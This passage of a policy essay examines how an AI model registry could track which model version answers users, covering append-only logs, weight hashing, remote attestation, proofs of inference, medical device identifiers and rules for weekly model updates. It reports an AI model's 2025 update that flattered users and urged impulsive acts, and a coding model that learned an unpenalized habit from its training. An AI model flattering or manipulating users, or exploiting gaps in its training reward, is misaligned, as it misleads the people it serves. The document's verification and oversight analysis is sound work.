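To prevent this, the registry could put its public entries in an append-only log. The entries become the leaves of a growing Merkle tree, and each day the registry signs and publishes the tree's root. If an official altered a March entry, the log would no longer produce any of the roots published since March. In a log of a million entries, the registry needs about 20 hashes (640 bytes) to prove that one entry is present, and roughly as many to prove that today's log begins with all of yesterday's entries, unchanged.

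This works only if outsiders keep the old roots. Otherwise a dishonest registry could rewrite the log and sign new roots, or show one log to the hospital and another to the court. Universities, foreign regulators and Northlake's competitors could each save the roots, which take up 32 bytes a day, and compare copies.

Northlake can still correct an honest mistake by filing a new entry that refers to the old one. Both entries stay visible, so a court could see that Northlake revised the medical report two days after the hospital complained. Rivals could also see how often Northlake releases a new Heron. For a model that isn't yet on sale, the registry could log only the record root and add the name at release.

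### Inspecting the loaded weights

The log fixes which weights Northlake registered. Someone still has to show that those weights are the ones answering the hospital.

An inspector could visit Northlake's data center and hash the weights in the GPUs' memory, as Gan and Ghodsi did. For Heron 3 that should take two hours at most, so the inspection would mainly require the inspector's time. Northlake would have to trust the inspector not to copy the weights, and the inspector would have to trust that the hashing program was reading the memory the model used.

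The inspector also sees only some of the servers. If 5% of Northlake's servers ran a different version of Heron, an inspector who checked 30 at random would miss them all about one time in five. A visit in May also can't show what the servers held in April.

### Remote attestation

Some processors can sign a statement about the software they have loaded. *KNOX* (2026) uses this feature to tie each answer to a set of weights. A protected area of the processor works with a GPU in a similar protected mode. The software hashes the weights once per run, and the prompt and answer on every call. The resulting record is a claim that this answer came from weights with this hash, on this prompt, inside this machine.

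If Northlake kept such records, the hospital could match the weight hash for a dose recommendation to an entry in the registry, even months after Northlake had retired that version of the model. KNOX hashes the context as part of the prompt, so the record could also be used to verify the supplier's instructions.

The inspector would also have to check the software, since a program could be written to report a false hash. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how auditors compare the processor's signed statement with fingerprints published for the source code. Public logs keep the statements so that an auditor can later check what ran on a given day.

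Attestation adds little work for each answer, since hashing a page of text takes a tiny fraction of a second. The weights must be hashed in full once each time a server starts. The protected mode also slows the chips, by an amount that depends on the workload, and the provider's protected GPU memory limits the size of the model it can run.

According to Song, the method requires trust in the chip maker's secret keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from signals such as timing or power use. The method works only on certain GPUs, and not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so a registry that required it would restrict the hardware that developers could buy.

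Northlake also owns the machines. Chip makers sell attestation mainly to protect cloud customers from each other, while a regulator needs it to resist tampering by the operator, who can open the case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a substantial but narrowing gap between today's commercial attestation and a version that would resist a state with physical access. Today's version is probably good enough for most disputes with a company that has a reputation to protect.

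### Proofs of inference

A proof of inference shows mathematically that a committed set of weights gives a particular answer to a particular prompt, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the provider or the maker of its chips.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype the company built with researchers from several universities and the cryptography firm StarkWare. The provider commits to a model once and then produces a proof for each request. The proofs are *zero-knowledge*, meaning they reveal nothing about the weights. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that one of Anthropic's proposed uses is letting regulators enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models.

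The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. It appears to be the largest model whose inference anyone has proved. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the commitment took 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Proving took 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

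*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves replies from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, but covers more of each reply, including every generated word, the random choices between words and the point where the reply stopped. The proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. The system therefore suits models with published weights, and a start-up that sells access to one, such as Qwen, could use it.

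| System | Largest model proved | Cost of proving | Proof and checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters, 17 billion active | 110 tokens a second on one GPU, 72 to 94 times ordinary serving | 18.78 MB, 17 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, 41 to 50 times the original computation | 134.8 MiB, 19 seconds |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion for a full-model proof | 450 seconds of GPU time | 8 MiB |

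Suppose Northlake handled 50 million requests a day, each 1,024 tokens long, and proving Heron's answers took as much computation as proving Maverick's. Proving every answer would keep about 5,400 GPUs running continuously and use up three commitments a day, which the registry would have to log. Proving one answer in a thousand would take about six GPUs. If the regulator chose which answers to check after Northlake had sent them, Northlake couldn't know in advance which ones it would have to prove, so it couldn't answer only those honestly.

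Northlake might fail such an audit even if it were honest. FlashProve and Sable both generate proofs for a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while companies normally serve models in floating point, which rounds differently. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B disagreed with the original on the most likely next token at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's disagreed at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Northlake could avoid the mismatch by serving the whole-number Heron to everyone, but the safety testers would need to have tested that version.

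FlashProve-Next avoids the problem by checking random samples of the computation that Northlake's servers did, allowing for normal rounding. Its commitment also covers the number format, the system prompt and the rule for choosing words, so a change to the prompt would be detectable. But Song's default settings would let a provider skip just under half of the computation in every response. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also checks samples, on models of up to 70 billion parameters, and commits to the weights once, at registration. Its prototype doesn't hide the weights.

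By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the word that follows the text so far, so a cheaper model that happened to pick the same word would pass. An optional setting checks every word, but against a looser standard. Anthropic also doesn't promise that its paper, machine-checked protocol and running code all describe the same system.

Each of these systems uses its own kind of commitment instead of the SHA-256 root that the registry would hold, so someone has to establish that both values came from the same weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) assumes that the weight commitment was computed correctly. A registry can't assume this, because Northlake could compute one value from the tested Heron and the other from a cheaper model. An inspector could check this by computing both values from the archived file, once per version.

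*AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research group FAR.AI, describes proving which version is running as "technically tractable with current methods". That seems right for auditing a few answers, at least for models like Maverick. Proving every answer from a busy service is still far too expensive, so attestation is the realistic choice there.

### False records and lost openings

A commitment can show that a record hasn't changed, but not that it was accurate. If Northlake trained Heron with 3 × 10^26 operations and committed to a record stating 8 × 10^25, the record would still match the commitment when opened. But the commitment would help a prosecutor seek Hadfield's penalties for incomplete or fraudulent filings, because it would establish what Northlake told the state and when.

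Researchers are trying to extend commitments back into training, where false claims are hardest to detect. *Training Witnesses* (2026) has the developer commit to the model's parameters and data at each training step, so that a verifier can later link a saved copy of the model to the record or check whether the record includes a particular fragment of data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tests cryptographic proofs of training on models of up to 13 billion parameters. The largest model took 130.6 seconds for a challenge of 512 tokens, a tiny fraction of the text used to train a frontier model.

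For derivatives, *Fine-Tuning Integrity* proposes a proof that a modified model's weights differ from the original's only within declared limits. A bank that had fine-tuned an open model could use one to show that it had changed the original only modestly, without disclosing its own weights. The proof would not show whether the model gave good advice.

A developer can also lose an opening by accident. If Northlake loses the 32 bytes of r, nobody can check the report against the commitment. Resaving the report in a newer program can also change a few bytes, so that it no longer matches. Northlake might benefit from such a loss after a patient has been harmed, so the law should treat failure to open a commitment as failure to keep the record. The registry should hold its own copy of most openings.

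Those copies make the registry worth attacking, and a thief who stole the openings could prove to a buyer that the material was authentic. For the most dangerous documents, such as descriptions of successful attacks on Heron's safety measures, an official could instead read the document at Northlake's office, check it against the commitment and leave without a copy. The registry would hold only the 32-byte commitment, which is useless to a thief, and Northlake could not later pass off an altered document as the original.

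### Government-only disclosure or wider access

McKernon and colleagues propose that, at first, the public could only search a portal to check whether a developer had registered a particular model. They cite the risk of leaks and argue that published details could push developers to race and neglect safety. They also think a closed registry would be quicker to set up because it would face less resistance from AI companies, fewer legal disputes over protected information and less public scrutiny.

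Avoiding public scrutiny is a poor reason for secrecy, even if it speeds up the legislation. The other reasons are better, and registers in other industries show how to limit secrecy to the fields that need it. According to McKernon and colleagues, the Food and Drug Administration publishes a drug's approval status but keeps clinical trial data confidential, and Europe's chemicals register publishes safety classifications but withholds the full composition. Patients use the drug records to confirm that a medicine is approved and to find cheaper equivalents. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps nearly all of its nuclear material database closed because publishing the locations would help thieves.

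Hadfield argues for confidentiality because the registry's purpose is to inform the state. Officials who can read every developer's filing can notice that one company has found a dangerous capability that the others haven't tested for. They couldn't do this if the registry held only commitments. The compromise of reading documents on site would make it harder, because officials would have to compare reports from memory or notes. The state should therefore have the contents of the training record and most test results.

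The argument for wider access is strongest when the officials' conduct is in question. If the regulator read Heron's medical report in March and did nothing, the hospital has reason to doubt the regulator if it later describes the report as reassuring. If a public log contains a commitment to the report, a judge could order Northlake to open that one field and confirm that it was the report the regulator had received. Independent auditors and customers can also use particular fields. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model needs the original's training compute to work out its duties under EU law, and the hospital group needs the medical report before it buys.

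The hospital shouldn't need anyone's permission to see the version's entry number, date, status and weight hash. None of these would help an attacker much, and without them the hospital can't tell which report to ask for.

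## Unique Device Identification for medical software

Medical devices sold in the United States, including software, must generally carry a code that leads to an entry in a public database, so hospitals can already look up most of their equipment. If the supplier's dosing assistant counted as a medical device, a nurse could copy the code from its "About" screen before calling the regulator.

Congress ordered the system in 2007, according to the FDA's proposed rule, *Unique Device Identification System* (2012). The FDA's final rule, *Unique Device Identification System* (2013), explains why. Hospital staff had to consult several sources to identify a device. These sources could be incomplete or disagree, and staff might confuse the device with a similar one. Investigators could not always tell which product an injury report was about. Hospitals also kept using recalled devices because finding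 them took too long.

The duty falls on the *labeler*, the company whose label the device carries when it goes on sale. This is usually the manufacturer but can be a company that repackages or relabels someone else's product.

### A code in two parts

A Unique Device Identifier (UDI) consists of a device identifier and a production identifier. The device identifier is fixed, and names the labeler and the version or model. The production identifier varies from one unit or batch to the next. It can give the lot, the serial number, the expiry date and the date of manufacture, if the label shows them. The National Library of Medicine's *About AccessGUDID* gives this example:

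(01)12345678901234(17)140102(11)100102(10)A1234(21)1234

Each number in parentheses marks the type of data that follows. The device identifier comes after (01). The rest is the production identifier, which gives an expiry date of 2 January 2014, a manufacturing date of 2 January 2010, lot A1234 and serial number 1234. A manufacturer can recall one bad lot by citing the device identifier and the lot number, and hospitals can keep using the other lots.

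Software has no factory batches, so the FDA treats its version number as a kind of lot number. If Northlake sold a program under the library's dummy device identifier, version 2.0 might display (01)12345678901234(10)2.0.

Part 830 of the FDA's regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Unique Device Identification* (2013), allows a device identifier to cover only one version or model. The labeler can never reuse the identifier for another product, even after withdrawing the original. A company that relabels a device must assign a new identifier and keep a record linking it to the old one.

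The regulation defines a version or model much more loosely, as all devices whose specifications, performance, size and composition fall "within limits set by the labeler". Two companies can therefore set different limits on what counts as the same version or model.

### Who issues the codes and where people look them up

The FDA accredits private organizations to run the numbering systems. Each must follow international standards, offer every user the same fair terms and guard against conflicts of interest with the companies it serves. The first accreditation lasts three years and renewals last seven. The organization gives each labeler its own company code, and the labeler then assigns identifiers to its products.

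Some commenters on the proposed rule wanted a single organization, or the FDA itself, to issue device codes. The FDA refused because many companies already used codes from private systems such as GS1's and might have had to renumber their products. The FDA can still issue codes if no accredited agency exists or if the agencies' fees would badly hurt many small businesses.

The labeler also has to describe each version or model in the Global Unique Device Identification Database (GUDID). An entry includes the labeler's name and a contact, the brand name, any version or model number on the label, the FDA clearance or approval number, and safety facts such as whether the device contains latex. If a new device identifier replaces an older one, the entry lists both. Anyone can search the public copy, AccessGUDID, by product, company or device identifier, and download the results. openFDA's *Unique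 Device Identifier Overview* describes an API for querying the same data.

According to the FDA's *Global UDI Database (GUDID)*, however, an entry only indicates which kinds of production identifier a device has. A pump's entry can show that each pump has a serial number without listing the numbers. This makes sense for pumps, because a list of every unit made would be enormous. For software, it means that the public can't look up which versions a company has released under one device identifier, or when.

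The FDA can also correct or delete an entry if the labeler doesn't fix a suspected error within 30 days. The regulation doesn't require the FDA to keep the earlier wording visible, as it would be in an append-only log.

### Programs without a box

A downloaded program has no package to print a barcode on. Under section 801.50 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), it meets the labeling rules if it displays its unique device identifier in plain text and includes the version number in the production identifier. The FDA's *Unique Device Identification System* (2021), guidance on the form of the identifier, says the text can appear whenever the program starts or through a menu command such as "About". If a company also sells the program on a disc, the package needs a label with both plain text and a barcode, but the downloaded and disc versions can share one device identifier.

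One commenter asked the FDA to exempt stand-alone software, arguing that a version number was enough to identify it. The FDA refused, replying that no other regulation required comparable identification. This was the right decision, since thousands of programs have a version 2.0, and the number identifies one of them only when given with the product and company names.

Annex VI of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), uses the same two parts, which it calls UDI-DI and UDI-PI, and also requires a readable code on screen. It adds that software with no screen of its own, such as a program that converts images for other programs, must be able to transmit its code through an API.

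### Which changes need a new device identifier

The FDA first proposed to define which changes would create a new version or model. Most of the about 56 comments on this part of the proposal called it too broad because minor changes would require new device identifiers. Software companies feared having to assign a new identifier with every update. Others pointed out that "version" and "model" have no standard meaning in the industry. The final rule leaves the decision to the labeler, who must assign a new device identifier only after concluding that the change has produced a new version or model.

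This spares companies pointless renumbering, but it makes the device identifier a poor guide to whether a product has changed. A company that doesn't want to draw attention to a change can set wide limits and keep the old identifier. The version number in the production identifier should still change, so a user who checks it on the screen can notice the change.

Under EU law, software needs a new device identifier after any modification that changes its original performance, its safety or intended use, or the way it interprets data. The regulation's examples include new or modified algorithms, a different operating platform and a new user interface. Minor revisions, such as bug fixes, security patches and improvements in operating efficiency, need only a new production identifier. MDCG's *UDI Assignment to Medical Device Software* (2018), guidance from a group of national regulators, lists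 changes to the product's name, critical warnings or interface language as also requiring a new device identifier.

The EU also has a third level above these two, the Basic UDI-DI. It groups products that share an intended purpose, a risk class and essential design features. Notified bodies, the independent organizations that assess devices, cite it in their certificates. The Basic UDI-DI resembles a registry entry for a family of AI models.

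### One imaging program through three updates

Suppose a company called Northlake sells hospitals a program, Heron Chest, that marks possible tumors on CT scans for a radiologist to check. In testing, version 2.0 found 88% of known tumors. Northlake then releases three updates.

| Update | Weights | EU rule | U.S. rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.1 closes a security hole in the code that imports scans | Same | Same device identifier, new production identifier | Same device identifier, new production identifier |
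| 2.1 uses weights trained on more scans and finds 93 tumors in 100 | New | New device identifier, because performance changed | Northlake decides, and the production identifier shows 2.1 either way |
| 3.0 also estimates how likely each tumor is to be cancerous | New | New device identifier, and a new Basic UDI-DI for the new purpose | Northlake decides, but would probably assign a new device identifier |

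If Northlake had set its limits at "finds at least 85 tumors in 100", versions 2.0 and 2.1 would be the same model in the United States, and AccessGUDID would list them as one product. The EU's database would list them separately. Suppose 2.1 found more tumors overall but missed more of them in patients with scarred lungs. A European hospital could tell from the device identifier that it had the affected product, but an American hospital, and anyone reading its report, would also need the version number.

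The EU's rule can also be hard to apply. Suppose Northlake quantized version 2.0 so that it ran on cheaper computers. The rule lists operating efficiency among minor revisions, but quantization changes the result for an occasional scan, and a change in how software interprets data requires a new device identifier. Northlake would have to repeat its tests to know which kind of change it had made, and only Northlake assigns the code.

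RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA lets manufacturers agree on plans for future software changes with it in advance, and that the European Commission has proposed something similar. Such a plan could let Northlake retrain Heron Chest without a fresh review each time. Northlake would probably still need the new device identifier in Europe, because the Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) leave the software rule unchanged.

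### How the system has worked so far

The rollout has been slow. The FDA's final rule gave makers of the highest-risk devices one year to comply, and makers of implants and life-supporting devices two. The full schedule ran seven years, to 2020, but the FDA's *UDI Basics* still describes the system as in its final phase, which covers the lowest-risk devices. The EU adopted its regulation in 2017 and opened its database, EUDAMED, to voluntary device entries in October 2021. Registration became mandatory on 28 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *UDI/Devices registration* page. Devices already on the market had until 28 November, about a week ago, according to *Mandatory use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices*, from Ireland's regulator, the HPRA.

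The FDA estimated in 2013 that the system would cost American companies about $86 million a year, with a range of $49 million to $123 million. It put no dollar value on the benefits, which it described as more accurate identification of devices in injury reports and better-targeted recalls.

Those benefits depend on hospitals recording the codes. The FDA's rule requires a UDI in mandatory reports of injuries and malfunctions, but it doesn't require hospitals to copy the code into patients' records, although the agency said it expected them to. If a hospital never recorded the code of an implant and threw away the box, a report written two years later may contain little more than a brand name. The share of injury reports with a complete code that matches an entry in GUDID, counted separately for device and production identifiers, would be a better measure than the number of entries, which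 doesn't show whether hospitals record the codes.

A software device's code is easier to record because it appears on the screen, but after an update the screen shows the new version's code. If the program updated overnight after a wrong dose, a nurse who opened the "About" menu the next morning might copy down the code of a version that was never used on the patient. To prevent this, the program would have to save its code with each result, which neither the American nor the European software rule requires.

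Europe doesn't yet have a working EU-wide database of incident reports that could be matched with device entries. *EUDAMED becomes mandatory on 28 May 2026*, by the consultancy Obelis, lists incident reporting among the modules that become mandatory only after the Commission declares them functional.

A device code can also be too specific. Contact lenses come in so many combinations of power, curve and diameter that giving each its own device identifier would have filled EUDAMED with entries regulators didn't need. The European Commission therefore introduced a "Master UDI-DI" for each group of similar lenses. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 16.4.2025 amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2197* (2025) postponed the change by a year, to 9 November 2026, because the guidance for manufacturers had taken longer to write than expected. According to the UK government's *Explanatory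 memorandum for COM 2025 3484*, the Commission adopted the same solution for spectacle frames, spectacle lenses and reading glasses in June 2025.

### What a model registry could copy

McKernon and colleagues cite the FDA's device database as a precedent for a model registry. Its most useful feature for that purpose is that each code has two parts. Suppose a registry assigned Heron 3 the number 0042 and numbered each set of weights after that, so that the seventeenth version was 0042-17. A hospital could use the first part to find the developer and the model family's safety reports, and the second to find which version gave the dose. The registry would hold the full 64-character hash of version 17, so nobody would have to copy it from a screen.

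The registry should make both parts of the identifier public, which GUDID does not. A frontier developer that released a new version every week would add 52 entries a year, far fewer than GUDID would need to list the serial number of every pump in the country.

Europe's API rule would suit frontier models well. Northlake could return 0042-17 with every answer, and the supplier could record the code with the dose. The code would still only be Northlake's claim about which model it was running, but a fingerprint test or attestation could check that claim.

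The duty on relabelers is a weak precedent for recording a derivative's parent. Under the medical rule, the start-up that quantized Heron 3 could keep the link to the old number in its own files, where it is of little use to someone who doesn't yet suspect a connection. A registry would need to include the link in the derivative's entry.

Independent issuers are harder to justify for frontier models, which only a handful of companies develop. Such issuers suited medical devices because thousands of companies already used private numbering systems. A registry could issue model numbers itself at almost no cost, but it should copy the rule that a developer can't reuse a retired number. If Northlake withdrew version 17 after the dosing error, no later model should appear under 0042-17.

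If 20,000 customers each fine-tuned Heron 3 through Northlake's API, giving each customized model its own public entry would repeat the problem seen with contact lenses. One public entry for the group, with the individual hashes kept in Northlake's files, would probably be enough for most of these models.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The EU's rule depends on a medical device having an intended purpose. Northlake can tell whether version 2.1 of Heron Chest performs differently because the program has one use and a test for it. Heron 3 writes code, drafts contracts and answers questions about blood thinners. New weights that improve its programming might make its dosing advice slightly worse, and nobody tests every use.

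The EU rule, applied literally to Heron 3, would require a new device identifier for almost every change of weights, since each would alter performance on some task. The first part of the code would then change as often as the second. The American rule would let Northlake define its own limits, and for a model with no particular purpose, Northlake could set them so wide that no update would cross them. A rule for frontier models needs a trigger that an outsider can check without knowing what customers use the model for.

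The medical system also starts from a product that regulators know. Many devices need the FDA's clearance or approval before sale, and the agency can remove a device from GUDID if it lacks a required clearance. A frontier model has no approved specification to compare a new version with. Even for devices, the EU warns that an entry in its database does not prove that a product complies with the law, and readers of a model registry would need the same warning.

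Model weights are also easier to copy than a physical device such as a pump, which a counterfeiter would have to build. Anyone who downloads the weights of a small Heron can offer a perfect copy without its identification code, so the registry needs the weight hash as well as the code.

Neither system fully covers products built on other companies' models. The EU assigns the UDI to the software as a whole, so the UDI on the hospital's dosing assistant would identify the supplier's product, not the Heron version inside it. If the assistant used the alias "heron-latest", its performance could change while its UDI stayed the same, because the supplier would not know that it needed a new one.

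The medical deadlines are also too slow for frontier models. Device makers have up to 30 days in the EU to update an entry after a change that doesn't need a new device identifier. In the United States, they have 10 business days if the changed information isn't on the label. A developer that replaced its weights every week could put four versions into service within the EU's 30 days, and a version that gave a wrong dose might be replaced before its entry was due.

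## Keeping entries current when models change every week

Registry entries go out of date faster when developers change their models more often, and in 2026 the large developers did so every few weeks. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists 14 new names for general-purpose models on eight dates between March and October. OpenAI changed something on at least 24 days between January and early November, or about one day in 13, if we also count specialised models, updates to the model behind ChatGPT and announced fixes, but not voice, image or video models.

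Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists 15 active models with earliest retirement dates in 2027. Those dates appear to fall a year after release, which would mean Anthropic launched all 15 in 2026, on 12 separate days. Google released three generations of its Flash model in six weeks, from late July to early September. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 in 11 weeks, according to its *Release Notes*.

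*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind the programming tool Cursor can replace its Composer model as often as every five hours. Its engineers collect users' reactions to the current version, adjust all the weights, run a set of tests and deploy the new version if the results are good. Replacing the model every five hours would produce 1,752 versions a year.

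Release notes give only a minimum count of model changes, because they list what a developer chooses to announce. One new Heron a week is a somewhat faster pace than the notes show for any of the four large developers, and far slower than Composer's.

### Four kinds of change behind one name

| What changes | Example from 2026 | Would a hash of the weights reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Cursor deploys a newly trained Composer | Yes |
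| Alias | OpenAI updates "chat-latest" on 7 October | Only if someone knows which version the name led to |
| Instructions, settings or filters | Anthropic lowers the default amount of reasoning in its programming tool | No |
| Serving software | OpenAI makes GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster with the same weights | No |

OpenAI introduced "chat-latest" in May and had pointed it at newer models four times by October, as readers of its documentation would expect. Names with version numbers can also be redirected to newer models. On 8 October, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. SpaceXSI did the same with an older speech model that month. A hospital supplier that had chosen a numbered version would have received answers from a different model without changing any code. Anthropic lets requests to a retired model fail, which is less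 convenient but alerts the supplier to the change.

Some announcements are unclear about which kind of change took place. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how they process images and advised customers to rerun their tests. Both models kept their names, and OpenAI didn't state in its note whether any weights had changed. Changes to filters are even harder to track. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with automatic checks that can stop an agent's conversation, and its changelog through early November lists no later changes to them. The checks may have stayed the same, or OpenAI may not announce such changes.

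### Behavior that shifted while the name stayed the same

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version three days later. In a note on OpenAI's account, also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison writes that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had already had five major updates since its launch. Users saw the same model name before, during and after the faulty update.

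A model's answers can get worse even when its weights stay the same. *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (InfoQ, 2025) reports that three faults in the software and hardware running Anthropic's Claude models made their answers worse in August and September 2025. One fault affected a small share of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and became more severe from 29 August, according to a status notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. A regulator who hashed the weights every day during this period would have found no change.

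Anthropic also needed time to work out which models the faults had affected. A second fault ended on 5 September, but the company did not add Claude Opus 3 to the list of affected models until 12 September, according to its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025). A registry therefore has to accept corrections to past entries and show when it received each one.

Changed settings and instructions caused a third episode, in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming tool to three changes:

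- From 4 March to 7 April the tool used medium reasoning effort by default instead of high, so Claude thought less before answering.
- From 26 March to 10 April a bug in sessions that had sat idle for an hour made the tool discard Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn.
- From 16 to 20 April an added instruction told Claude to keep its answers short.

The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one of the broader tests Anthropic ran later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic had introduced the instruction on the day it released Claude Opus 4.7, so a programmer who noticed worse code that week could easily have blamed the new model. Customers who called the same models directly through the API were not affected.

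Outsiders are also losing some of the tools they use to detect silent changes to models. GPT-6 Astra returns no word probabilities and doesn't let users set the temperature, Anthropic removed the temperature setting from its API in October, and Google has deprecated it. The most sensitive tests need either word probabilities or control of the temperature, so the registry will have to rely more on developers to report their own changes.

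### The 20% rule, worked through

The 2024 design by McKernon and colleagues has the most detailed rules for updating a registry. A new version joins an existing model family, and the family's entry describes its most capable member on each of several measures. The developer files a full submission only if the new version exceeds that member by, for example, 20% in size, training compute, training data or score on a test of a dangerous capability, or if it crosses a set score on such a test. For smaller changes, the developer reports only the new version's name. Twice a year, the developer confirms or corrects the whole entry.

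The design has two conflicting age limits for a family. A version needs a full submission if it appears more than about three years after the family's first registration, but a model deployed more than two years after that date has to go into a new family. Under the two-year rule, no family could add a version late enough for the three-year rule to apply, so legislators would have to pick one. Even two years looks long, given that GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and OpenAI will shut it down on 11 December 2026.

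Suppose Northlake trained Heron with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it every week with another 10^24, which is 0.5% of the original. After *n* weeks the total is

2 × 10^26 × (1 + 0.005*n*).

The total first exceeds 120% of the original at the forty-first update, so for 40 weeks Northlake would only have to send names. About 26 of those updates would fall between confirmations, and any of them could change the model's behavior. GPT-4o's faulty update was in full use for three days, so a confirmation every six months would have had less than a 2% chance of falling on one of those days.

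This calculation compares each Heron with the last one that had a full submission, which is a generous reading of the rule. The design's wording is "the most capable model versions in its family", and each weekly Heron becomes the most capable by compute as soon as Northlake reports it. The next week's version exceeds it by less than 0.5%. Under that wording, the 20% trigger would never apply to a model that grows in small steps, and only the age limit would force a new submission.

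The design permits a 10% error in reported compute, which loosens the rule further. If Northlake overstated the first Heron by 10% and understated every later one by 10%, true compute could grow by almost 47% before reported compute rose by 20% (1.2 × 1.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.47). That would take 94 weekly updates instead of 41.

Ordinary fine-tuning would add very little, since reaching 20% would take 400 typical runs of 10^23 operations. The instruction that made Claude worse at programming used no training compute.

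McKernon and colleagues argued against the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 because they would burden companies without revealing much more about safety. But in the six months between 5 March and 3 September 2026, OpenAI went from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra, with two generations in between. A half-yearly confirmation is too slow to keep up with that pace, and it would not show which model a hospital was using on a particular afternoon.

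### Other ways to trigger an update

The alternatives differ in how many entries they produce and who has to judge whether a change matters. The table assumes Northlake puts 52 new sets of weights into service in a year.

| Method | Entries a year | Who decides what a change requires | How Northlake could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hash for every release | 52 short ones | Nobody, because software sends them all | Call a release an experiment, or change instructions instead of weights |
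| Tiers by size of change | 52, of which perhaps 40 are minor, 10 moderate and 2 major | Northlake, unless officials can reclassify | Split one large change into several small ones |
| Test results | 52 sets of scores, plus a full submission whenever they move | Whoever writes the tests and sets the limits | Train Heron on the tests, or repeat them until it passes |
| Quarterly filing | 4 full ones | The calendar | Switch to a cautious version just before the filing date |

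Automatic hashes take the least work and judgment. Ten developers with five models each, all updated weekly, would send 2,600 short records a year, which a modest database could handle. Composer alone could produce 1,752, still a small number for software. The difficulty is defining a release. Cursor tested improved versions of Composer 1.5 on some of its users before adopting them, and Northlake could run a risky Heron for months as a "test" on a tenth of its customers. The duty should therefore begin with the first request from anyone outside the company, however small the test.

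A hash doesn't show whether a change was important. Tiers are meant to, but regulators have found it hard to draw the line between them. China's draft standard called for a new assessment after "important" updates without defining them, American device rules leave the decision to the manufacturer, and the EU's one-third test applies only when another company makes the change. If legislators use tiers based on compute, they should measure growth from the last full submission, require an exact total for each run, and let officials move a change into a higher tier.

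Test results are closer to what people care about. Northlake would run a fixed set of tests on every new Heron and file a full submission if any score moved too far from that of the last fully described version. As with fingerprint checks, chance would cause some false alarms: 20 independent tests with a 1% false alarm rate would flag an unchanged Heron nine or ten times a year. Repeating each failed test once would cut that to about one every ten years, but the rule would have to allow exactly one repeat, or Northlake could rerun a test until it passed.

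Tests also miss problems that nobody thought to test for. Composer learned to ask users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because its training never penalized it for code it hadn't written. Cursor tests every version before deployment, but its engineers found this habit by monitoring the service. A 20% limit, as in the 2024 design, would not have flagged the 3% drop that Anthropic considered serious enough to reverse immediately.

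The main advantage of periodic filing is that it needs no definition of a significant change. Its weakness is that it misses versions released between filings, so a quarterly report on Heron would describe only one version in 13.

Registries would probably work best if developers filed a hash for every release and a full submission at least once a year. Developers would also file a full submission whenever the change in test scores or the total compute used since the last full submission passed a set limit. Northlake would then file 52 short records a year, which software could send automatically, and probably fewer than a dozen long ones. Officials could concentrate on the long ones, and a court would still have records of all 52 versions to choose from.

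### A chain of versions and a history of names

When models change every week, a registry needs a permanent identifier for each model family, linked to a record for each version and a history of which names referred to which versions.

A family identifier stays the same when the product name changes. In May 2026, three days after introducing "chat-latest", OpenAI gave notice that it would retire the names "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" and "gpt-5.3-chat-latest", according to its *Deprecations*. If Northlake did the same with Heron, the family number 0042 would stay, and a hospital with the old name in its files could still find the entry. A new family could begin with each new pre-training run, which an auditor can confirm from the training logs. McKernon and colleagues would apply any requirement on one member, such as stronger security, to the whole family, which discourages developers from putting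 everything into one family to save work.

The seventeenth Heron in the family would have a record like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 0042-17 |
| Previous record | 0042-16, with a hash of that whole record |
| Trained from | 0042-16 |
| Weights | Root hash |
| Other released files | Root hash of templates, tokenizer and configuration |
| First outside request | 7 April, 10:00 UTC |
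| Last full submission | 0042-12 |
| Test scores | A commitment, with the scores in the confidential part |

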